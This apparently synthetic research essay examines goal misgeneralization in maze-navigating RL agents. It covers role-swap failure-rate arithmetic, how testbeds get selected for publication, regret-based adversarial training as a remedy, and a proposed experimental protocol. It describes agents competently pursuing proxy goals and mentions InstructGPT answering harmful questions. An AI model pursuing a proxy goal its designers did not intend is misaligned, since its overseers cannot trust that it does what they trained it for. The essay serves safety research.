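Averaged over both labellings, one with colour as the intended feature and one with shape, the failure rate is 50% whether agents always follow colour, always follow shape or choose at random. The failure rate under one labelling therefore measures a preference between the two features, not a general tendency to misgeneralize.

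If the agents reach neither object in a share q of tests, the average failure rate over all labellings with two features is (1 − q)/2, so it varies only with the agents' competence. With q at 6%, it is 47%. If k features each point to a different object and the agent always reaches one of them, the average is 1 − 1/k, so adding a third feature raises it from 50% to 67%.

This calculation applies only if no training level separates the features. If some levels do, the designer's choice of goal changes the rewards, so the two labellings produce different agents. For example, if 1% of training levels separate colour from shape, agents trained with shape as the goal might still follow colour in 70% of tests, while agents trained with colour as the goal might follow shape in 4%. The average failure rate would be 37%. A method that made better use of the separating levels would lower this average,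 so swapping the roles is a useful way to compare training methods.

The 50% average also doesn't mean that half of all real goals will go wrong, because designers don't pick their goals at random. If the features people want are usually harder to learn than the proxies that coincide with them, as Langosco and colleagues expect, failure will be more common than success. A testbed can provide evidence about this only if its pair of intended and proxy features resembles the pairs designers meet elsewhere.

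Even p may not describe a stable preference. Dorn and colleagues trained agents in an environment where the researchers could specify some goals explicitly but not others, and the agents pursued mixtures of goals. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act much like an explicit instruction, which they call "implicit goal conditioning". In a maze, for example, an agent might follow colour in 95% of levels with an open centre and in 5% of the others. If half the test levels had an open centre, p would be 50%, even though the agent's choice was nearly always predictable from the walls.

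### Matching the pair to the purpose

A researcher needs only one clear case to show that a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal, and an easily learned proxy is useful for this because it makes failure likely. The failure rate in that case cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the researcher chose the intended and proxy features to produce them.

An easily learned intended feature can hide the risk of goal misgeneralization. If agents always choose a large, bright star (the intended goal) over a small, dim ring (the proxy), the training method looks safe, but it might fail if the designer swapped their sizes.

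Tests of a remedy are sensitive to how strongly the agents favour the proxy. In the model that Brown and Young used for their maze agents, the chance of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose a remedy always shifts that difference by 2 points towards the intended object:

| Proxy's lead before the remedy | Proxy chosen before | Proxy chosen after |
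|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 27% |
| 4 points | 98% | 88% |

The remedy has the same effect on the scores in both rows, but it cuts failures by 46 percentage points in the first and by 10 in the second. A researcher who tested it only on a weakly favoured proxy would report that it reverses the agents' preference, but it would look nearly useless to one who tested it only on a strongly favoured proxy.

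### Testbeds that researchers kept

Researchers may also try several testbeds and publish the ones in which agents misgeneralize. Suppose the rate at which agents follow the proxy is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across all the feature pairs researchers might try, so the average is 50%. If they publish only the pairs with a rate of at least 80%, the published average is 90%.

The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, from the team behind Shah and colleagues' paper, gives a rare account of this process, though partly from memory. One of the team's testbeds was a gridworld in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* reports that, after training in short episodes full of monsters, the agent kept collecting shields in longer episodes even when no monsters were left.

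The team had to adjust this environment "quite a bit" to get clean results. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. Another early agent moved almost at random, possibly because the apples and shields were so densely packed that it had little reason to plan a path.

Any test of goals would have required fixing the second problem, because an agent that wanders at random can't show which goal it has learned. The faster monsters, by contrast, strengthened the proxy by removing a rival strategy and making shields more valuable in training.

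The team also dropped ideas that didn't work. They guessed that a language model accustomed to summarizing news might make up facts when it summarized essays that contained no facts. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed strange, not like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. By contrast, a test in which a language model asked redundant questions while evaluating expressions worked immediately.

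Two examples came from existing systems and needed no tuning, so selection can't explain every reported case. In one, the language model InstructGPT gave detailed answers to harmful questions. However, the researchers weren't sure this was goal misgeneralization, because the people rating its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first. When a commenter suggested that competent misgeneralization was not the default in most situations, one of the researchers agreed about the systems of that time but expected this to change as systems became more capable.

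### A remedy that looks for counterexamples

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy on three pairs of goals and also varied how easily agents could detect one of the proxies. In each environment, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze with randomly placed walls. The network's input is a stack of grids, called channels, that encode the objects as follows:

| Environment | Intended goal and its encoding | Proxy and its encoding |
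|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese, one channel | Top left corner, no channel of its own |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese, one channel | Dish, six identical channels |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, one channel | Collect keys, one channel for keys in the maze and one for keys held |

In most training levels, the cheese was in the corner in the first environment and on the dish in the second, and the third environment had 3 keys and 10 chests. In the test levels, the cheese was elsewhere in the first two environments, and the third had 10 keys and 3 chests.

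The researchers repeated the dish across six channels to encourage agents to follow it and produce a clearer case of misgeneralization. Six copies make a feature √6 (about 2.4) times as strong by the measure of amplification used for classifiers. In the two-weight model, a shortcut with that advantage supplies 6/7 (86%) of the output.

By their first theorem, training can accept a policy that always follows the proxy if the share of training levels that separate the goals, α, is no larger than the tolerated shortfall in return, ε. With returns between 0 and 1, such a policy loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If separating levels make up 90% of deployment and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

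The remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses levels where the agent does badly compared with what is possible. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return for the true goal and the maximum covers all policies π′. Minimax expected regret training seeks a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the adversary's worst mixture of levels.

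The second theorem shows that training to minimize maximum regret prevents goal misgeneralization. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. This holds whichever feature is easier to learn, but it assumes that training can reach levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy and that the reward is correct in those levels.

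The researchers compared three practical methods, all of which updated the policy with PPO:

- **Domain randomization** samples levels from a fixed distribution. It served as the baseline.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them.
- **ACCEL** also makes small changes to levels from the store. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a separating one.

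Both adversarial methods require the best possible return in each level. The researchers either estimated it as the highest return any agent had reached there during training or calculated it exactly, which is possible in small mazes but rarely elsewhere.

Domain randomization needed about 10% separating levels to prevent misgeneralization in both the keys and chests environment and the corner environment. In the corner environment, every adversarial method prevented it at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

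ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests when it had to estimate regret. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the highest possible return there was too low and the adversary missed useful levels. When there were no separating levels, the adversarial methods had none to find, and ACCEL succeeded only when the researchers let its edits create some.

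Regret was also essential to the method. When the researchers made the adversary minimize the agent's return instead, it filled about 80% of its store with corner mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents then failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

The most useful experiment on feature choice varied the number of channels encoding the dish. With one channel, the dish and the cheese were encoded equivalently, and every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even when levels that separated the two were rare. Extra channels made domain randomization much more prone to misgeneralization but had little effect on the adversarial methods.

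This is direct evidence that making a proxy more available can cause misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents. The first theorem allows failure at the same α whatever the encoding, but in practice the number of channels affected whether agents failed.

With one channel for the dish, the remedy would have improved little on the baseline, which already did fairly well. Using six channels made the baseline do worse and left more room for improvement. The researchers didn't try several channels for the cheese and one for the dish, so the experiment shows only what happens when the proxy has the advantage.

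### Is it useful to know which proxy wins?

Evan Hubinger, whose idea led to the cheese maze, warned in 2019 that such an experiment could be trivial, because if a researcher makes two rewards identical in training, it is no surprise when the agent follows the unintended one. He thought the experiment would still be worthwhile, since it would capture much of the problem. But he also wanted a demonstration in a more natural environment, where nobody had deliberately made the rewards indistinguishable.

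The role-swap calculation makes his warning more precise. If competent agents always reach one of the two objects, their failure rate must be at least 50% under one of the labellings. A researcher who chooses the label afterwards can therefore always find misgeneralization. The calculation doesn't show whether the agents keep their skills when the features separate or which feature they follow, but the experiment can.

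Rohin Shah, who was later first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied to Hubinger that he doubted the second of these was very useful to know. He thought there are so many possible objectives that ordinary training will almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, and that knowing which one doesn't help much. He accepted that the research would probably produce unexpected insights but thought other work was more valuable.

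Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results give Shah's view some support. Their method works without knowing the proxy in advance, because an adversary that searches for high regret can find the levels where the proxy fails, whatever the proxy is. If such methods worked reliably in complex environments, a designer might never need to rank the possible proxies.

But training can't always supply those levels, and the designer then has to rely on what the agent learns by default. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asks whether the aligned goal is the simplest one that fits the training setup and, if not, whether designers could make it so. To do that, they would need to know what makes a goal easy to learn.

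Brown and Young argue that safety guarantees require predicting behaviour in situations outside training, and they offer a method for doing this in their mazes. The method represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them, assuming that preferences shift towards whatever earns more reward. Given only an agent's training history, it predicts how often the agent will reach each of two objects, or neither, in new mazes. Its predictions were accurate, including for types of training history that the researchers had not used to fit it.

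This answers the claim that learned goals are too varied to predict, but only for a small set of colours and shapes. Shah's doubt was about systems with far more possible objectives, so a model of red crosses and blue rings doesn't settle it. Such predictions are more clearly useful to experimenters. Unless they know how strongly an agent favours a proxy, they can't tell whether a remedy worked because it was good or because the pair of features was easy.

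### A procedure for one maze pair

Suppose a designer wants to compare a star and a ring. In training, the star sits inside the ring, and the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching their shared square. In the conflict test, the star and ring occupy different squares, and their distances from the mouse vary independently. The following procedure would show how the result depends on the design.

The designer runs two single-feature controls, one with a reward for the star and one with a reward for the ring. Before running any conflict test, the designer records the prediction that the agent will favor whichever feature was learned faster.

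Parts of this step have been done before. Brown and Young trained some agents with an unrewarded second object in the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents only on levels that separated the cheese from its proxy, but they never trained agents to pursue the proxy, so they had no matching control for it. Using learning times to predict which of two goals a maze agent will follow is only a proposal so far.

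The star and ring are matched for visibility. Each covers the same number of pixels in the image the network receives, after any shrinking, and occupies one colour channel against a black background. The star is red and the ring blue in half the runs, and the colours are reversed in the other half, so an advantage for one channel cancels out. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have published work using enlarged objects and black backgrounds, and the single-channel dish matched the cheese exactly. Reversing the colours across runs is a proposal.

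**The designer can swap the intended goal and the proxy.** If the star and ring always coincide in training, this requires no new agents. The designer reports the failure rate twice, once with the star as the intended goal and once with the ring. If a remedy uses levels where the star and ring are separate, testing it requires two sets of agents, one rewarded for the star in those levels and the other for the ring. Brown and Young rotated the training goal through all 12 of their coloured shapes, which is a partial precedent, but swapping the roles to test a remedy is a proposal.

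The designer varies availability in both directions by changing the brightness of the objects, so that the ring is 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as bright as the star. On a scale from 0 to 255, the two objects could be at 60 and 240 in the extreme settings and both at 120 in the middle one. The designer has to repeat the single-feature controls at each setting because brightness affects learning time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the availability of the proxy in published work. Giving the intended feature the advantage as well is a proposal for maze agents.

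Estimating how often agents prefer the ring takes many seeds. If half of all possible agents prefer it, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight agents and 5 with 100. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have already trained hundreds of agents on one goal, and this much training is manageable in a small maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' domain randomization runs took about 40 minutes each on one GPU, so 100 seeds at each of five brightness settings would take about 330 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for their main experiments. The controls would add to this.

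The designer plots a curve showing, for each brightness ratio, the share of tests in which agents reach the ring first, counting only tests in which they reach either object. The designer separately reports the share of tests in which agents reach neither. If the curve crosses 50% where the ring is half as bright as the star, the ring is easier to learn at equal brightness, and halving its brightness cancels that advantage.

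The designer should also report the results for each seed, since an average of 50% could come from agents with no preference or from two groups with opposite preferences. Splitting the tests by distance and wall layout would help reveal the kind of mixture Dorn and colleagues describe.

Brown and Young reported the share of tests in which agents reached each object or neither, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted performance against the share of separating levels for several encodings of the dish. A proposed further curve would plot maze agents' preference against the relative availability of the two features, from cases where the intended feature is more available to cases where the proxy is. To evaluate a remedy, the designer would plot one curve with it and one without, using the same small share of separating levels for both. The horizontal distance between the curves would show how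 much brighter the proxy must be to cancel the remedy's effect.
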